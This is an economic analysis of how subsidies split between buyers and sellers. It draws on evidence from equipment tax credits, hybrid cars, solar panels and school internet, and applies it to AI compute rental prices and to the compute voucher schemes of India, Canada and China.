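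Hassett and Hubbard then reanalyzed Goolsbee's data. Prices and tax breaks both drift over the decades, and two drifting series can look related when neither affects the other. When the researchers compared year-to-year changes instead, the price effect disappeared. They also found no long-run relationship between the two series.

This is good evidence that buyers in the subsidising country keep most of the subsidy, but weaker evidence that sellers gain little. If the world supply elasticity were 1 and the demand elasticity were the 0.6 that Hassett and Hubbard use, a 10% American credit would raise the world price by only about 0.8%, which is much harder to detect than 7%. Sellers would still gain about 38 cents per dollar of credit. As with a subsidy for only a few GPU users, most of that gain would come from unsubsidised buyers, in this case abroad.

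Later studies mostly support Hassett and Hubbard on prices. *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives* (House, Mocanu and Shapiro, 2017) reproduced Goolsbee's result with his original data and years, but found little or no effect on equipment prices with revised data covering 1959 to 2009. A subsidy worth one percentage point raised purchases of equipment by almost 2%, but American production by only a little over 1%. Foreign producers supplied much of the difference. Imports grew from less than 5% of American equipment investment in 1967 to more than half in 2015.

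In the same study, the prices of business buildings, which nobody can import, did rise with tax breaks. A compute subsidy could likewise raise the price of data centres if it is large enough to make companies build more of them.

Equipment makers' costs offer another explanation for Goolsbee's result. Whelan (2000), in *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices*, points out that tax breaks tended to change at the same time as the prices equipment makers paid for their own inputs. After accounting for those costs, Whelan found no link between tax breaks and equipment prices.

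I'm less confident about one result that seems to point the same way. From 2002, American companies could deduct more of the cost of some equipment immediately. Investment in that equipment rose sharply, and House and Shapiro, in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, found no evidence that prices reacted. But their own theory predicts that prices should have risen by the full value of the subsidy. A company that will use a machine for decades can easily buy it a year early to get a temporary tax break, so sellers should be able to charge more. House and Shapiro suggest that investment may have been limited by the buyers' ability to absorb new equipment, or that errors in the price data may have hidden an increase.

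The evidence on computers is limited. House and colleagues left computers and software out of their estimates because technical progress changes their prices so much. Hassett and Hubbard included office and computing machinery, but the standard error on their year-to-year estimate for it was more than twice that for any other type of equipment. A world market also helps only if some supplier has more to sell. Trade can move AI chips between countries, but it can't add chips if manufacturers are already at full capacity.

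### Hybrid cars in short supply

Evidence from the Prius is relevant to compute because buyers kept the tax credit during a shortage. *The Incidence of Tax Credits for Hybrid Vehicles*, an earlier version of Sallee's study, used three sharp changes in the federal credit that followed from a 2005 law. If Toyota and its dealers had been capturing the credit, the price before the credit should have jumped when the credit grew and dropped when it shrank, but it didn't.

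Sallee's explanation is that finding a car takes effort, so people who hear that prices are high may not bother to look. A carmaker that cares about those customers may prefer to keep its price steady during a shortage and let people wait. If the price doesn't change, whoever receives the subsidy keeps it.

A cloud company that wants a reputation for stable prices might keep its posted price fixed when a subsidy is introduced. A subsidy taken off researchers' bills would then stay with the researchers, while one paid to the company for each GPU it installed might stay with the company. Both outcomes would be less likely where the company negotiates prices with each customer.

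Gulati, McAusland and Sallee (2017) studied subsidies for hybrid cars in Canada and showed that a buyer may respond by choosing a better-equipped car or by haggling less. Both raise the price, but the buyer who chooses a better-equipped car gets something for the extra money. The equivalent for compute would be a research group that moves to newer chips.

Sellers of used electric cars in the United States don't seem to have captured much of a more recent tax credit either. In *Equitable Energy Transitions?*, Allcott, Kwon and Snyder (2024) used dealers' records and found that prices rose only a limited amount after the credit became available.

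### Solar panels and market power

Pless and van Benthem (2019), in *Pass-Through as a Test for Market Power*, compared California households that bought solar panels with households that leased them. According to the trade site pvbuzz, each subsidy dollar lowered the price by about 78 cents for buyers and $1.53 for lessees, so lessees received more than the whole subsidy. Measured by price alone, the seller's share was about 22% for purchased systems and minus 53% for leased ones.

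Pless and van Benthem interpret a price cut larger than the subsidy as evidence of market power rather than fierce competition. Competitive sellers already charge about what a system costs them, so they would lose money on such a cut, but a seller with a large markup can make it without a loss.

Suppose a leasing company with no rivals makes the most profit by charging 1.53 times its costs. It charges $15,300 for a system that costs it $10,000. A $1,000 subsidy cuts its cost to $9,000, so it lowers its price by $1,530, to $13,770. Its profit per system falls from $5,300 to $4,770, but sales grow by about 36% and total profit by about 22%, assuming the kind of demand that makes this markup the most profitable. Customers and the company both gain, though customers still pay 53% more than the system costs the company.

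Leasing companies collected the subsidy on leased solar panels but passed at least some of it on to households, so a subsidy paid to the seller doesn't always stay with the seller. If compute prices fall sharply after a subsidy, that could similarly mean they were well above cost to begin with.

### Discounts on school internet

The American E-Rate programme, which has run since 1998, pays between 20% and 90% of what a school spends on internet access, with more for poor and rural schools. According to *The Benefits from Bundling Demand in K-12 Broadband Procurement* (2024), a school posts the service it needs, internet companies bid, and the school picks the most cost-effective offer. Either the school or the company then claims the subsidy.

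The scheme was large relative to its market from the start. NBER's *Government Internet Subsidies and Student Achievement* reports subsidies of up to $2.25 billion a year, compared with the estimated $3.3 billion that public schools spent on computer hardware, software and training in 1999. The annual cap had risen to $4.5 billion by 2023.

In *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, Goolsbee and Guryan (2006) found that California schools had about 68% more connected classrooms per teacher than they would have had without the E-Rate subsidy. This implies that schools would have connected about three in five of those classrooms anyway. Before E-Rate, about half of classrooms in the richest schools had internet access, compared with 8% in schools where at least three quarters of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Goolsbee and Guryan write in *World Wide Wonder?*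 (Education Next) that the programme clearly narrowed that gap.

Broadband subsidies for Florida schools didn't measurably improve test scores. Wallsten's *Do Broadband Subsidies for Schools Improve Students Performance* examined nearly all of the state's schools from 2016 to 2019 and called the link between the subsidies and performance "minuscule at best". A compute scheme could likewise fail to improve research if it is judged only by how many GPU-hours it hands out.

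School internet speeds did improve. In 2023, 74% of school districts met the government's target of one megabit per second per student, up from 8% in 2015. But the E-Rate subsidy was already 17 years old in 2015, and internet connections got faster everywhere, so not all of the improvement was due to it.

These studies of access and test scores don't show how much of the money went to internet companies. A school with a 90% discount saves only $20 a month by choosing an $800 offer over a $1,000 one. The bidding rules are supposed to make up for this weak incentive to save, but they can't do much where only one company bids.

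The demand estimates allow a rough calculation of how much of the subsidy internet companies might capture. Goolsbee and Guryan put the demand elasticity between 0.9 and 2.2, with the strongest response in urban schools and those with many Black and Hispanic students. Under the basic competitive formula, with every buyer subsidised, internet companies would capture roughly 47% to 69% of the subsidy if the supply elasticity were 1, and 15% to 31% if it were 5. Neither supply elasticity comes from E-Rate data.

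### Estimates from the four groups of markets

Most of the shares below are estimated from prices, so they exclude what sellers earned on extra sales. The shares for research pay and equipment are converted from published results, and the share for graduate loans is per dollar lent.

| Market and study | Form of subsidy | Seller's share | What seems to drive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas graduate programmes (Black and colleagues) | Loans up to the full cost | 64% | Universities set the cost, and so the loan limit |
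| US undergraduates (Lesley Turner) | Fixed grant | 12% overall, over two thirds at selective private colleges | Colleges' pricing power and wish for poorer students |
| US families with tuition tax relief (Nicholas Turner) | Tax relief | About 100% | Colleges set each student's discount |
| US rent vouchers (Collinson and Ganong) | Higher rent ceiling | About 89%, less if homes improved unseen | Tenants pay no more below the ceiling |
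| French rentals (Fack) | Benefit for all poor tenants | 78% | New demand and slow building |
| Finnish rentals (Eerola and colleagues) | Higher allowance | About 1% | Little new demand, and most tenants pay any increase |
| Medicare Advantage, 2001–03 (Cabral and colleagues) | Fixed sum per member | 46%, partly higher costs | Number of rival insurers |
| Medicare Advantage, 2007–11 (Duggan and colleagues) | Fixed sum per member | About 88%, partly higher costs | Weak competition |
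| US research staff (Goolsbee) | Government research spending | About 23–33% | Slow growth in the number of scientists |
| US equipment, older data (Goolsbee) | Tax credit | Up to 70% | Slow supply, though later data don't support this |
| US equipment, 1959–2009 (House and colleagues) | Tax credits and deductions | About 0% | Imports |
| Toyota Prius (Sallee) | Tax credit for buyers | About 0% | Toyota's concern for later sales |
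| California solar (Pless and van Benthem) | Subsidy per system | 22% bought, −53% leased | Large markups that sellers can cut |
| US school internet (Goolsbee and Guryan) | 20–90% of the bill | Not measured | Probably how many companies bid |

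## How far extra demand raises the price of AI compute

How a compute subsidy splits between buyers and sellers depends on the elasticities of supply and demand, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of either for AI compute. We can still make a rough guess from rental market reports, which show which parts of the supply chain are at capacity and how much rents changed when demand jumped.

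### Where supply gets stuck

Nvidia designs its processors, but other companies manufacture them. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the chip-manufacturing market at 67.6% and the cost of a new factory at $5 billion to more than $20 billion. Once a processor is made, a packaging plant joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Both the packaging and the memory need special production lines, so spare capacity elsewhere in the chip industry helps little. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an early 2026 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists TSMC's 3-nanometre production, high-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory among the things in short supply.

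Nvidia has to book supplies well ahead. Its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times its revenue for the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. Nvidia also decides which customers get chips first. Hyperscalers bought 56% of its data-centre products by value that quarter. Sales to other customers nearly tripled in a year, raising their share from about 31% to 44%.

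More companies therefore have chips to rent out, but a research group may not benefit, because specialist GPU clouds often lease whole clusters to one hyperscaler for five years. The hyperscaler then passes the capacity on to an AI lab.

The chips also need a building with enough electricity. The consultancy BCG reports that only 1% of data-centre space is vacant and that customers commit to about 92% of new capacity before it is built.

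Over a few months, a cloud company can rent out little more than the chips it has already installed. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, which are earlier-generation Nvidia chips, half the providers it asked had none available. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026. Idle chips could fill some of the gap, since BCG cites use rates as low as 5% in some companies' clusters, and some renters did sublet. But most customers with on-demand machines kept them even after prices rose, perhaps because they doubted they could get them back.

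Supply responds much more over several years. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and will ship 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Dividing that growth by the rise in rents would not give a supply elasticity, because chip makers probably planned much of the expansion before rents began to rise.

### Rents from 2023 to 2026

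The H100 has the longest price record. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives two useful series. The composite index combines prices from many clouds and gives hyperscalers more weight. The one-year range covers the middle half of prices in a survey of the contract market.

| Period | Composite index, per GPU-hour | One-year contract, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | Not available | $2.70–3.40 |
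| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

GPU rental prices fell for two years because cloud companies had plenty of GPUs and wanted to keep them in use before newer chips arrived. A voucher scheme in 2025 would mostly have put idle GPUs to use.

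Then demand for AI agents and for generated images and video used up the spare capacity. The midpoint for one-year contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The composite index barely moved over those months, even though on-demand H100s were sold out from February. Cloud providers seldom change their on-demand prices, even when they have no machines left to rent.

Prices for newer chips rose more. The investor Tunguz reports that the hourly price of a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. At one point customers paid $14 an hour on Amazon's cloud for interruptible B200 time, which is normally cheaper than uninterrupted time.

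The market turned again in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports from SemiAnalysis data that contract rents for the B300 and GB300, later Blackwell products, fell by 10%, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. SpaceX, a large-scale renter of GPUs to other companies, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

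New supply explains the fall better than weak demand does. Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts of computing online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3,000 megawatts. About 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting also needs new tenants because of new American export rules. Some of this capacity won't be ready until 2027, but buyers can already reserve it, so they have less reason to accept a high price now.

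In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, says that deals for roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer are getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters cost more. Musk has an interest in saying this because SpaceX rents out GPUs, though it was also trying to rent them from others at the time.

H100 rental prices vary widely depending on where a funder looks. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals at specialist clouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Google's list price in July was about $11.06, and IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found prices from $1.38 to $12.29. A $10,000 voucher buys about 3,650 hours at $2.74 but only 900 at Google's list price. Part of the difference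 reflects better networks, storage and support. Even so, a group can lose far more by paying list price than it would from any rise in rents caused by subsidies.

### Where the scarcity profits go

The memory shortage of 2026 shows how a bottleneck at one stage raises prices along the whole supply chain. In the first quarter, contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four and five times their respective levels a year earlier. Server makers then raised the price of AI servers by much more than the cost of the parts had risen. At those prices, some cloud companies expected poor returns on new clusters, so they delayed or abandoned them. With less new capacity coming, rents rose on the GPUs already running.

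Memory makers and server makers could gain from the first two price rises. The gain from higher rents went to whoever had GPUs to rent at the new price. SemiAnalysis singles out clouds with short contracts and many H100s as beneficiaries. A cloud that had leased out its GPUs for five years at the old rent had to wait for the lease to end before it could charge more. Until then, its tenant had cheap computing and might even sublet it.

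Nvidia has kept most of its profit so far. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion, or 67 cents per dollar of sales. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 74.8%. It expects that margin to fall to 71% to 72% next quarter. On forecast sales of $130 billion, that drop would cost Nvidia about $4 billion, some of which probably goes to memory makers. Nvidia may not bear the cost for long. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing strategy for the next financial year.

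A specialist cloud's earnings depend mostly on how long its customers commit. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares yearly revenue per megawatt with the cost of building that megawatt, which is $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years. Five-year contracts bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt a year, while contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million, or two to four times as much. Research groups usually sign short contracts, so they tend to pay the higher rates. Some of the difference may come from newer chips and later signing dates. The cloud must also cover power, staff and interest from this revenue, and it risks having no tenant when a short contract ends.

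Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't report their profits on GPU rental separately from the rest of their cloud businesses, but their prices suggest a wide margin on small, unplanned purchases. When Sochat and Milroy checked, Amazon charged between $55 and $92 an hour on demand for a machine with eight H100s, but $31 if the customer reserved it in advance, a price at which Amazon presumably doesn't lose money.

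When GPUs are scarce, a voucher dollar spent on a short rental first raises the cloud company's profit. Chip and memory makers can take part of that profit later, when the company orders more hardware at higher prices.

### What a billion dollars of vouchers would do

Public research schemes are tiny compared with the market for AI compute, which BCG puts at $360 billion in 2025 and expects to grow about 45% a year, to $2.3 trillion in 2030. Voltage Park donated one million GPU-hours to the American pilot scheme. If JPMorgan's figure for AI chips shipped in 2026 is right, those chips could together supply that many hours in under four minutes.

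Suppose all public schemes together hand out $1 billion of vouchers a year, and every hour of compute they buy is new demand. The $1 billion is a round number, not a total of actual budgets. It equals 0.28% of the 2025 market, or what the market would add in two or three days at BCG's growth rate.

The elasticities are also assumptions. The table below uses 0.1 for supply and 0.4 for demand over the first few months, and 4 for supply and 1 for demand over several years. SemiAnalysis calls demand relatively inelastic for now, because AI tools can return five to ten times what companies spend on them, so higher rents deter few customers. The price rise is the vouchers' share of the market divided by the sum of the two elasticities.

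BCG's total covers chips, GPU rental and the AI services that run on them, so it may count the same computing more than once. The second row therefore assumes that rental is a third of the total, and the third row that only a tenth is open to short-term customers. Both fractions are guesses, and the table illustrates the theory rather than estimating what any scheme has done.

| Market in which vouchers compete | Price rise over months | Price rise over years |
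|---|---|---|
| All AI compute, $360 billion | 0.56% | 0.06% |
| GPU rental, $120 billion | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Short-term rental, $36 billion | 5.6% | 0.56% |
| **Sellers' total gain, any row** | **$2 billion** | **$0.2 billion** |

For each dollar of vouchers, sellers gain $2 over months and 20 cents over years, whichever market voucher holders compete in. Unsubsidised customers pay almost all of this gain.

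Research schemes have little effect on compute prices. Even the 5.6% increase would be hard to detect in a market where rental prices can fall by 10% in a month, and it would reduce a research group's hours by only about a twentieth. But in the short-term market, unsubsidised customers, including startups and scientists without grants, pay for the sellers' gains.

The $2 figure is probably too high for most years. Subsidies pay for some computing that would have happened anyway. About three in five of the classrooms connected with the school internet subsidy seem to have been ones that would have been connected without it. If the same share applied to compute, sellers would gain 80 cents instead of $2. The hyperscalers also use many of their own chips, so part of the gain is a higher notional rent that one department charges another. In a market with spare capacity, like 2025's, extra demand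 would hardly raise rents, though a cloud provider would still earn its margin on each idle machine rented with a voucher.

Shortages can also be worse than the table assumes. The rental price of B200s more than doubled in six weeks in the spring of 2026, which is hard to explain unless both supply and demand were very unresponsive to price. That price came from the short-term market, where a few urgent buyers can raise prices a lot.

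### Schemes that are large in their own market

In a hypothetical country, vouchers are valid only at local cloud providers, which sell $300 million of computing a year and cannot easily import more chips. The government adds $100 million of vouchers for groups that had not been buying any computing.

With the elasticities for the first few months, local prices rise by about 57%, and the vouchers buy 36% fewer hours than the government planned. This estimate assumes that the elasticities stay constant as the price rises, because the change is too big for the simple formula. With the elasticities for several years, prices rise by 6%. Sellers gain about $1.76 per voucher dollar in the first case and 20 cents in the second, much as they do worldwide, but recipients now feel the price rise too.

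China comes closest to this among large countries. Nvidia's sales forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips there, and the new American rules block Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres. Imports kept the price of ordinary equipment steady when American tax breaks increased demand, but they can't do that for Nvidia's best chips in China. How much a subsidy like Shanghai's raises rents will depend largely on how fast Chinese chip makers can expand. Shanghai's scheme is also open to businesses, so it may cover a much larger share of local demand than a programme for university researchers would.

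A short list of approved suppliers can create the same problem in an open economy. If only three small cloud providers qualify and all are full, recipients can't use their vouchers for idle machines at a fourth, unapproved provider. The funder can avoid this by approving more suppliers or by letting recipients hold their vouchers until capacity is free.

### Do AI companies crowd scientists out?

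Some scientists already struggle to get machines at any price. Sochat and Milroy, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, report that customers often have to ask a cloud company for permission to use a scarce type of machine, and that permission doesn't guarantee one is available. In one performance study, part of a cluster started and then sat idle because the rest never arrived, which cost $4,000. Sochat and Milroy suspect that clouds serve their biggest spenders first, but they can't confirm it because the companies don't explain how they allocate scarce machines.

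Contract terms also work against scientists. Most big specialist clouds prefer customers who commit for at least a year, and contracts of three months or longer typically require a quarter of the money up front. Some of the largest no longer rent out single machines. A scientist may need a large cluster only a few times a month and usually pays from a one-time grant, so they can't use the cheap long contracts.

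Old chips don't solve the problem either, because groups willing to use H100s can't count on AI labs to give them up after moving to newer chips. In early 2026, the labs were renewing their H100 and H200 leases, sometimes at the rent they had agreed two or three years before.

This looks like crowding out, though nobody seems to have counted the research projects it delayed or stopped. The problem arises mainly during shortages. Commercial demand also helped fund the expansion that made GPUs plentiful in 2025, when a one-year H100 contract cost 44% less than in early 2023. Scientists who run large simulations may be at a disadvantage for longer, because chip makers now design mainly for AI and some simulations need more precise arithmetic than AI does.

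The fall in rents since November 2026 should help research groups more than most customers. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had access to four GPUs, and small deployments are the ones getting cheaper. A fixed-dollar voucher now buys more GPU hours than it did in October, provided the group pays market rents rather than an outdated list price.

A funder could get better terms by signing a long contract itself and sharing the hours among many groups, which need machines at different times. But it would then carry the risk that rents fall. A funder that locked in the typical one-year rent of early 2023 for several years would have been paying about 80% more than the going rate by October 2025.

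## Vouchers and cost-sharing in India, Canada and China

India, Canada and many Chinese cities pay part of the cost when a company or research group rents AI computing. India's government sets the price by auction before it subsidises anyone. Canada lets each company agree a price with its supplier, then refunds a share. Chinese cities introduced vouchers while the country's largest cloud companies were keeping most of their best chips for their own use.

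### India's auction

India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has ₹10,372 crore to spend over five years (₹103.72 billion, or about $1.2 billion at the early-2025 rate of roughly 86 rupees to the dollar). Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, cites an analysis that puts compute subsidies at over 40% of the total.

*Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a press release from India's electronics and IT ministry (MeitY), describes the first auction. In August 2024 the ministry invited companies to offer AI chips over the cloud. Nineteen applied, ten passed the technical checks, and the ministry opened their price offers on 22 January 2025. Each company had quoted hourly prices for the types of chip it could supply, on demand or for one, six or twelve months. The lowest bidder for each type joined the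 approved list first, and the others could join if they matched its price. Startups, academics, public bodies and other approved users can apply for time on the chips, and the mission pays up to 40% of the cost.

The matching rule weakens the incentive to bid low, because a company that bids high and loses can still join at the winning price. The auction brings prices down only if at least one company wants the business enough to undercut the rest anyway. If only one company offers a type of chip, it faces no pressure to lower its bid.

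The ministry listed a market price of ₹480 an hour for one Nvidia H100 SXM chip. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, won with a bid of ₹170. A 40% subsidy takes off another ₹68, so the user pays ₹102. The user saves ₹378 in total, of which ₹310 (82%) comes from the bidding.

But few customers would have paid ₹480. The ministry listed a set of eight of the same chips at ₹11,208 an hour, or ₹1,401 per chip, though E2E bid ₹170 per chip in both cases. The listed price for the set is about $130 an hour, while Sochat and Milroy found Amazon charging $55 to $92 an hour on demand for a machine with eight H100s. In several other categories, the listed price is exactly one and a half times the bid at every contract length. Either those bidders discounted their list prices by exactly a third, or someone calculated the list prices from the bids.

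One-year contracts allow a fairer comparison. E2E bid ₹130 an hour for a one-year H100 contract, against a listed price of ₹352.50, and a 40% subsidy lowers the user's price to ₹78. Measured from the listed price, bidding again accounts for about 81% of the saving. But one-year H100 contracts cost around $2.00 an hour, or ₹172, in SemiAnalysis' survey at the time. Measured from that rate, the user saves ₹94, of which ₹42 (45%) comes from bidding and ₹52 from the subsidy. The auction still got a price about a quarter below the going rate.

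The subsidy may also have raised the winning bid, since users pay only ₹0.60 of each extra rupee on the price. If E2E would have bid ₹150 on demand in an unsubsidised auction, it received ₹20 of the ₹68 subsidy, a seller's share of 29%. If it would have bid ₹170 regardless, the seller's share was zero.

### Did competition lower the bids?

The winning on-demand bids were only 11% below listed prices for Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, but 65% to 82% below for several types of Nvidia chip. Many Indian companies could buy Nvidia chips and rent them out, whereas anyone offering Amazon's chips had to resell time on Amazon's cloud. Stronger competition to supply Nvidia chips would explain the difference.

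However, all the 11% discounts came from one company, Locuz, which also took 11% off three sets of eight Nvidia chips. The table shows some of the on-demand bids.

| Product | Lowest bidder | Listed price per chip-hour | Winning bid per chip-hour | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 SXM, single | NxtGen | ₹645 | ₹140 | 78% |
| H100 SXM, single | E2E | ₹480 | ₹170 | 65% |
| H100 SXM, set of eight | E2E | ₹1,401 | ₹170 | 88% |
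| H100 PCIe, single | CtrlS | ₹378 | ₹252 | 33% |
| H100 PCIe, set of eight | Locuz | ₹1,401 | ₹1,246 | 11% |
| A100 80GB, single | E2E | ₹226 | ₹151 | 33% |
| A100 80GB, set of eight | Locuz | ₹584 | ₹519 | 11% |
| Amazon Trainium, single | Locuz | ₹153 | ₹136 | 11% |

Comparing bids for the same chip avoids the unreliable listed prices. Locuz won the H100 PCIe, a plug-in version of the chip, in sets of eight, at a price per chip almost five times what CtrlS bid for a single one. A set can be worth more per chip because the chips work together, but E2E charged nothing extra per chip for its set of eight. So the chip can't explain Locuz's high prices. Perhaps nobody else bid for the sets Locuz won, which would support the idea that competition matters. Or perhaps Locuz resells another company's cloud at a fixed discount and would have bid the same however many rivals it had.

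The bids don't follow costs closely. NxtGen asked less for an H200 than E2E did for an H100, although the H200 is newer and has more memory. Some bidders may have bid low to enter a new market, in which case their prices are a poor guide to what they would charge once established.

Other charges in this auction came down along with chip prices. The lowest storage bids were 94% or more below the listed prices, and E2E offered to move data out of its cloud for free. Suppliers could otherwise have bid low on chips and recovered the money through these charges, much as Georgia's colleges recovered money through room and board.

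### What Indian users got

India's government now advertises more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour, nearly one third of the global average cost according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), an official briefing. The ₹65 looks like an average over all chips, including cheap ones, after the subsidy. The average winning bid after three rounds was about ₹115, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), and the full 40% subsidy would reduce that to about ₹69. H100s went for about ₹140 before the subsidy, so even a user with the full subsidy would pay about ₹84 an hour for one.

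The price before the subsidy, ₹140 (around $1.60) an hour, is still low compared with completed H100 rentals at specialist clouds, which averaged $2.74 an hour in October 2026. H100 suppliers therefore seem unlikely to have captured much of the subsidy through higher prices.

But users also need chips that are ready on time and leases that are long enough. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports that by mid-June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved in the first two rounds. Jio Platforms and CtrlS hadn't installed any, though their deadline was 7 August.

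In *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) quotes the consultant Abhijeet Kate, who says that a seven-day limit on leases puts fine-tuning jobs at risk. Kate also complains of short contracts and uncertain prices, which are awkward for startups that have promised their own customers fixed prices. If a research group loses one day's work in every seven when its lease runs out, each hour of usable work costs ₹119 rather than ₹102, and neither the supplier nor the state gains from the difference.

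Omprakash Subbarao, who runs an R&D arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that many of the available GPUs suit running models better than training advanced ones. Subbarao also wants guarantees of reliable service and mentions past outages, but these happened at AIRAWAT, a public supercomputer, so they aren't evidence against the companies in the auction.

Demand has been weaker than supply. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026. All 38,000 GPUs running at once could deliver that in about ten days.

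That total probably leaves out the largest grants, which go to companies building general-purpose models for Indian languages. One of them, Sarvam, received 4,096 H100s from the cloud company Yotta. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* gives the cost as ₹246.71 crore and the subsidy as ₹98.68 crore, or 40%, although it also quotes an unnamed source who says the state pays the whole computing bill for such models. The mission had paid about ₹112 crore in GPU subsidies by then. If that figure includes Sarvam's grant, the grant makes up 88% of it. At E2E's one-year price of ₹130, the full ₹246.71 crore would buy 19 million GPU-hours, twice as many as the 237 projects got between them.

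Sarvam may have to give much of this back. The state received debentures in return for the subsidised GPUs, and these should convert into a stake of 1% to 2%, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI*. At the valuation of about $1.5 billion from Sarvam's latest funding round, the stake is worth $15 million to $30 million on paper, compared with about $11.5 million for the ₹98.68 crore subsidy. The state could therefore end up ahead, although it may not be able to sell the stake at that valuation. Yotta keeps its fee either way. Treating the subsidy as a gift to Sarvam would overstate Sarvam's gain.

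### Paying for five years in advance

A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and that the government had accepted the industry's request to sell the spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. Yadav reports in *E2E Networks Bags ₹136 Crore International Order* that E2E has taken a 36-month international order worth ₹136 crore. Foreign sales do not deprive Indian users of compute while GPUs are idle. If Indian demand picks up, however, suppliers will have a reason to favour foreign customers, who pay more.

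In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government itself plans to buy five years of GPU time and hand it out as people apply. That is 438 million GPU-hours, 47 times what the 237 projects received. At the earlier average bid of ₹115 per GPU-hour, it would cost about ₹5,000 crore, close to half the mission's budget. If users took up only half the hours, each hour used would cost ₹230 before subtracting any user payments.

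A supplier can use such a guarantee to raise money and no longer has to worry about idle machines, so the state should get a lower price in return. In the first auction, E2E charged 24% less per H100-hour for a one-year commitment than on demand. The official who explained the new round used on-demand rates as examples. If the state paid those rates for five years, it would give suppliers the guarantee without getting that discount.

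Sahdev objects to the whole approach, arguing that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help. GPU rental prices generally followed that pattern until the shortage of early 2026. Over five years Sahdev is more likely to be right, and a state that has bought five years of GPU time in advance will bear the loss if prices fall.

To measure the seller's share in India, a researcher would need both the winning and losing bids and the number of bidders for each chip. Suppliers' invoices to private customers would show the same chip's unsubsidized price that month. The five-year round offers another test. If bids for a given chip don't fall relative to world rents once the state guarantees the sales, suppliers have kept the value of the guarantee.

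### Canada's fund as a contract

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund started with C$300 million for small and medium-sized companies. Government of Canada (2025) presented it as help with immediate needs while private investors built more computing capacity in the country. Under the first-phase rules in the federal innovation department's *Program Guide* (ISED, 2025), the fund paid up to two thirds of a company's costs for Canadian cloud computing and up to half for foreign computing, which would stop qualifying in April 2027. Each project needed between C$100,000 and C$5 million in eligible costs. A company had to lead it, so universities and nonprofits could take part only as partners.

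In May 2026, the Government of Canada announced C$66 million for 44 projects, an average of C$1.5 million each (Government of Canada, 2026). Applications had closed the previous July. The typical one-year H100 rental price rose by about 20% between spring 2025 and March 2026, so a company that had applied with an old quote may have faced higher costs by the time it received a decision.

Applicants needed a contract, invoice or other paperwork showing that a compute purchase was in place or under way. This gives some protection against capture, because a supplier that has already signed can't raise its price when the grant arrives. The protection is weaker if the supplier knows about the application and the two sides are still negotiating. The rule is bad for additionality, though, because a company that has already signed was probably going to buy the compute anyway.

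Companies also had to pay the supplier first and claim the fund's share back later. Having to find the full amount up front gives them some reason to care about the whole price, not just their share. It also makes the fund less useful to companies short of cash, which may be the ones whose plans depend on it. Some awards were repayable, and a company that must repay the money gains only what it would otherwise have spent on borrowing.

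The rules let companies combine grants from several levels of government to cover up to 100% of eligible costs. A company with full coverage would have no direct reason to prefer a cheaper supplier, at least until it used up its award.

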